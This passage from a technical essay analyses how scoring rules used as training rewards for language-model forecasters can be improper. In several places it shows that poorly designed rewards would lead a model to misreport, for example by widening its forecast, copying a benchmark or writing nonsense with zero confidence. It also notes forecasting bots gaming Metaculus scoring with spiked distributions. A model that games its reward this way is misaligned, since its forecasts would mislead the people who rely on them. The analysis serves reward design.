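If the CRPS covers only the thresholds inside the range, dividing it by the width of the range gives the average yes/no Brier score over those thresholds, which lies between 0 and 1. But a cautious question writer sets a wide range, and a better forecast then improves the score only a little. A similar mismatch of scale may have weakened the ranked probability reward in *GPU Forecasters*.

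Dividing by a standard deviation is better, but it can't come from the forecast being scored. A normal forecast's expected CRPS is 0.56 of its standard deviation if the forecast is honest and 0.23 if it is extremely wide, so the model would do best to widen its forecast without limit. It is safer to store a forecast that the model wrote for the same question before training, and divide by that forecast's spread. The spread needs a lower limit, because an overconfident stored forecast would otherwise give its question a huge weight.

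A scale can also depend on the outcome by accident. Programs write many training questions from news articles that contain the answers. If such a program sets the range from zero to twice the answer, dividing by the range means dividing by twice the outcome. The range would also reveal the answer, which is its midpoint.

### Weighting by the outcome

Dividing by the outcome seems an obvious way to remove units, since it turns errors into percentages. It also makes the score improper. Suppose a quantity will be 1 or 100 with equal probability, and a forecast puts probability p on 1. The CRPS is 99(1 − p)² if the outcome is 1 and 99p² if it is 100. After division by the outcome, the expected score is

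½ [99(1 − p)² + 0.99p²],

which is lowest at p = 100/101, or 99 per cent. The honest forecast has an expected score of 12.5 and this one has 0.49, so a model would learn to ignore an outcome that happens half the time.

The same thing happens with any weight that depends on the outcome. Let q_k be the believed probability of outcome k, w_k its weight and S a strictly proper score. The expected weighted score is

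Σ q_k w_k S(p, k) = W Σ r_k S(p, k), where W = Σ q_k w_k and r_k = q_k w_k / W.

The r_k are nonnegative and sum to one, so they form a distribution, and the sum on the right is the expected score of someone who believes r. Because S is strictly proper, the best report is r. r equals q only if every outcome with a positive probability has the same weight. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) credits this result to Gneiting and Ranjan (2011). Ye and colleagues found a distortion of the same form when GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which makes the weight 1 over the standard deviation.

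The error grows with the forecaster's uncertainty. If the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed with standard deviation s, dividing the score by the outcome multiplies the median of the best report by e^(−s²). The median falls by 1 per cent when s = 0.1, or about 10 per cent uncertainty, and by 63 per cent when s = 1.

*STReasoner* (2026), which trains a language model to reason about time series, uses such a reward. A multiple-choice answer earns 1 or 0, and each predicted number earns 1 minus the ratio of its error to the true value, with a minimum of 0. The minimum reduces the bias, but a model with s = 1 still maximises its expected reward by answering about 70 per cent of its median. To avoid division by zero, the formula adds a tiny constant to both the error and the true value, so a correct prediction of 0 has a ratio of 1 and earns nothing.

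Dividing by a benchmark forecast's error has a worse effect. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) describes a standard scale-free measure, the CRPS of a model divided by the mean absolute error of a benchmark. This is reasonable as a summary of many forecasts, but as a reward on each question it would teach the model to copy the benchmark. The weight on the model's CRPS grows without limit as the outcome approaches the benchmark's forecast. An exact copy always scores 1, while any other report has an infinite expected score if the outcome can fall arbitrarily close to the benchmark's forecast. Subtracting the benchmark's score doesn't change the model's incentives, because the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the model's forecast.

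Selecting questions by their outcome is also a form of weighting, because the discarded questions get a weight of zero. Turtel and colleagues trained on a set in which 27 per cent of the questions resolved yes. Discarding 63 per cent of the questions that resolved no would balance the set. A model trained on the rest would get its best expected training score by reporting 23 per cent for an event with a 10 per cent chance.

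Evaluating forecasters only on the disasters that happened has the same flaw, and it favours whoever always predicts disaster. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) recommends weighted scoring rules instead. For a single number, one such rule weights the thresholds in the CRPS:

∫ v(x) (F(x) − H(x))² dx.

Each threshold is a yes/no question with its own Brier score, and the weight v(x) is fixed in advance, so the score stays proper. Giving more weight to thresholds above some level makes the score more sensitive to the forecast for extreme values, whether or not one occurs.

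Capping the score can also make it improper. Suppose the outcome is 1 with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.4, and the CRPS is capped at 10. The honest forecast scores 10 whichever outcome occurs. A forecast that is certain of 1 scores 0 or 10, for a better (lower) average of 4. Limiting the range of thresholds bounds the score and keeps it proper.

### Logarithmic scales

Weighting each threshold x by 1/x turns the CRPS into the CRPS of the logarithm, because dx/x is the change in ln x. The score then measures errors as ratios and doesn't depend on the units, which was the purpose of dividing by the outcome. In the example with 1 and 100, the best report is again 50 per cent on each.

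Quantile scores work on a logarithmic scale too. Taking logarithms of both the outcome and the stated quantile doesn't change which is larger, so the best report is still the true quantile. Qin and Andriushchenko used this property when they scored the QuantSightBench intervals on logarithms. Means don't have this property. A model rewarded for a low squared error on logarithms should state the geometric mean, which is below the ordinary mean.

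A log scale can't be used for inflation, temperature changes or trade balances, because they can be negative and negative numbers have no logarithm. Zero is also a problem because its logarithm is infinite. An honest lower quantile for a death toll may be 0, and the interval then has infinite width. A log scale also exaggerates errors near zero. Inflation of 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1 counts as a doubling, though few people would care about the difference.

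Adding 1 before taking the logarithm allows zeros and keeps quantile scores proper, but it makes the scores depend on the units again. If a share doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the transformed value rises by 0.05, but it rises by 0.61 if the same share is written as 5 and 10 per cent. For numbers that can be negative, a designer can use the inverse hyperbolic sine of y/c, which is roughly proportional to y near zero and behaves like a logarithm far from it. The constant c must be fixed before the outcome is known.

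A logarithmic scale also doesn't give every question equal influence. The gasoline price is predictable to within about 4 per cent, so an error of half a standard deviation adds only about 0.003 to its score. The number of views of a new video may be uncertain by a factor of ten, so an error of half a standard deviation adds about 0.16.

### One log score for every kind of question

Metaculus avoids most of these choices by using the log score for every kind of question. Changing units shifts every forecaster's log score by the same amount, so GRPO cancels the shift when it subtracts the group's mean. The half-standard-deviation error adds 0.125 to the expected log score whether the forecast is in dollars, cents or vehicles. A yes/no forecast of 50 per cent for an event with a 74.5 per cent chance adds the same amount.

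The disadvantage of the log score is that one confident miss can dominate a batch. If probabilities can't go below 0.001, the limit Turtel and colleagues used, the worst yes/no log score is 6.9, while the narrow inflation forecast that missed by five standard deviations scored 11.1. Mantic's researchers, writing for Thinking Machines, found training less stable with the log score than with the bounded Brier score, even on yes/no questions. Bracher and colleagues say that whether such severe penalties are desirable depends on the application, and that the CRPS can seem lenient in some. A designer can limit the penalty by setting a minimum density for every forecast, as Metaculus does.

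### Bonuses for the right answer

Many rewards combine a proper score with a bonus point for a correct answer. The bonus is itself proper if a program takes the most probable entry in the reported distribution as the answer. Its expected value is then the true probability of that entry, which an honest report maximizes. The sum of a strictly proper score and this bonus is therefore strictly proper.

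A model can also write its answer in a separate field. The average reward is then

q_a − (expected score of p),

where a is the written answer, q_a its true probability and p the written distribution. The two parts share no variable, so the model does best to name the most probable answer and to report honest probabilities. The bonus can have any positive size. However, the reward has no term that makes the fields agree, and a partly trained model can name one answer and give another the highest probability. In GPU Forecasters, the paper defines the predicted range as the most probable one, but the model also writes it as its own entry. If the program scored that entry, the run that rewarded only correct ranges gave the probabilities no training at all.

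The size of the bonus does matter when the model writes one answer and a confidence in it, as in the reward from Damani and colleagues, because changing the answer also changes what the confidence refers to. With a bonus of λ, an answer with probability q of being correct earns λq − G(q) on average, where G(q) is the expected penalty of an honest confidence. The slope of G is steepest at q = 0, where it equals the gap between the worst and best penalties. If the bonus is smaller than that gap, some answers will earn less than an answer that is certainly wrong.

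For the Brier score the gap is 1. If a designer doubles the Brier term to strengthen calibration but leaves the bonus at 1, the average reward becomes q − 2q(1 − q). This is negative for every q between 0 and 0.5, so a model whose best guess has a 40 per cent chance of being right would do better by writing nonsense with zero confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues' guarantee for bounded proper scores therefore depends on scaling the bonus along with the score.

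For numbers, a bonus that seems harmless can lead the model to misreport its distribution. Suppose that on the inflation question with peaks at 3.0 and 4.2 per cent, a forecast earns an extra point if its median is within 0.1 of the outcome. The honest median, 3.11, earns the point with probability 0.23, while a median of 3.0 earns it with probability 0.27. Shifting just enough probability to move the median worsens the expected CRPS by less than 0.001, so the model gets a better expected score by misreporting. A separate field for the point estimate fixes this, because the model can write 3.0 there and keep its distribution honest. Another fix is a bonus whose expected value is highest at the honest median, such as the negative absolute error.

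### Five proper scores on the same questions

Turtel and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of proper scores as rewards. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on yes/no questions from the news five times, with the same data and settings and a different strictly proper score each time. Two of the scores were the log and Brier scores. The third was the spherical score, the probability given to the outcome divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²), for which higher is better. The other two belong to the beta family, which is easiest to understand through a formula that covers all five. The penalty for a forecast p is

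∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc from p to 1 if the event happens,

∫ c w(c) dc from 0 to p if it doesn't.

The weight w(c) sets how much errors near the probability c matter. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected penalty changes at a rate of (p − q)w(p) as p rises, so forecasting q minimizes the expected penalty for any positive weight. A constant weight gives half the Brier score, and 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the log score. The spherical score's weight is nearly three times as high at 50 per cent as at the extremes. The Beta(2,8) score puts most of its weight on low probabilities and the Beta(8,8) score on those near 50 per cent.

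The weights change how heavily a score penalises the same error. The Brier score penalises reporting 2 per cent instead of 10 as much as reporting 42 instead of 50. The log score penalises the first error 6.5 times as much as the second, and Beta(8,8) penalises it less than a ten-thousandth as much.

Each trained model answered the 965 test questions five times. The table gives averages over all the answers. Lower is better for the Brier score, log score and calibration error.

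| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUROC | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

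All five rewards improved the Brier score significantly, and four of them ended within 0.004 of each other. The fifth, Beta(8,8), had a calibration error more than twice the lowest. This is probably because it puts very little weight on low probabilities, and many honest forecasts are low when fewer than three in ten of the events happened.

The ranking of the top two did not hold up when Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs three times each. The log reward had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. Individual runs ranged from 0.1638 to 0.1670 for the log reward and from 0.1635 to 0.1682 for the Brier reward, so chance in training matters more than the choice of reward. The AUROCs were equal. On the log score, all three log-trained models beat all three Brier-trained ones, though the closest pair differed by only 0.001.

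A clearer difference appeared when they used a statistical model to split the improvement into three parts. Bias is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low, information is the variation in forecasts that follows the outcomes, and noise is the remaining variation. The table shows how much each part improved, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score.

| Reward | Bias | Information | Noise |
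|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

For all five rewards, more than half of the net gain came from reduced bias. In the repeated runs, the Brier reward again added more information than the log reward, while the log reward again reduced bias and noise more. Averaging several answers removes noise but can't add information, so it should help the Brier-trained model more. Taking the median of five answers improved that model's score by 0.0038 and the log-trained model's by 0.0026.

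The rewards may not have directly caused these profiles. The two models with the largest gains in information, trained on Brier and Beta(8,8), also wrote the longest answers, and the extra reasoning could explain their gains. Turtel and colleagues list the unequal answer lengths as a limitation of the study, along with using a single base model and not tuning the settings for each reward.

The study gives a reason to expect that reasonable proper scores will give similar results on numeric questions, since the CRPS is a sum of Brier scores over thresholds and the log score of a range is the ordinary log score with more possible answers. But the problems in this section could not arise in the experiment, because every question had the same scale, each forecast was a single number with no shape to get wrong, and the limit on probabilities kept the log score below 7. The study therefore can't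 show how training behaves when one question's reward is a thousand times another's, or when a model can give a very narrow distribution in the wrong place.

### Results by kind of question

The best evidence on how well systems forecast different kinds of question comes from Metaculus' tournaments, which compare a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. Using the same questions controls for their difficulty, which otherwise makes scores on different kinds of question hard to compare. On yes/no questions that resolve yes, the score is 100 times the natural log of the ratio of the bot team's probability to the professionals'. Higher scores are better for the bots, and 0 is a tie.

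| Kind of question | April–June 2025 | Questions | January–April 2026 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 | 55 | −2.5 | 63 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | 17 | −5.0 | 9 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | 21 | +3.5 | 21 |

In Metaculus's 2025 results, the multiple-choice score implies that the professionals gave the correct answers about 1.4 times as much probability as the bots did. By 2026 the ratio was about 1.05. Over all questions, the bots' score rose from −20.0 to −1.25 (95 per cent interval −4.87 to 2.37), so the 2026 tournament doesn't show which team was better.

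The differences between kinds of question are much less certain. Nine multiple-choice questions are too few to support a ranking, and Metaculus warns readers not to give these comparisons much weight. It gives no confidence intervals for the numeric questions because the scores were too far from normally distributed.

The bots' lead on numeric questions also has two possible causes other than better forecasting. First, when a continuous question asks for a count, such as Airbus deliveries in a month, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which raises their density at the outcome. Bots can submit this "porcupine distribution", as Metaculus calls it, through a program, while people would have to draw each spike on a screen. Metaculus converts such questions to its discrete format when it discovers the problem. Second, its system rejects numeric forecasts with little or no probability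 inside the question's range, so bots aren't penalized for their worst forecasts, though the website also prevents people from submitting forecasts that bad.

Correcting forecasts after the fact also helped more on yes/no questions than on multiple-choice ones. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus' analyses and other research, reports that logistic recalibration improved the Brier score on two quarters of bot forecasts by 0.016 for yes/no questions and 0.005 for multiple-choice ones. This method fits a curve that shifts and stretches a forecaster's probabilities to match past outcomes. The yes/no gain is about three-quarters of the 0.021 that Turtel and colleagues got from training with the Brier score. The bots and questions were different, but the similar size of the gains fits Turtel and colleagues' finding that most of their gain came from removing bias, which a simple correction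 can also do.
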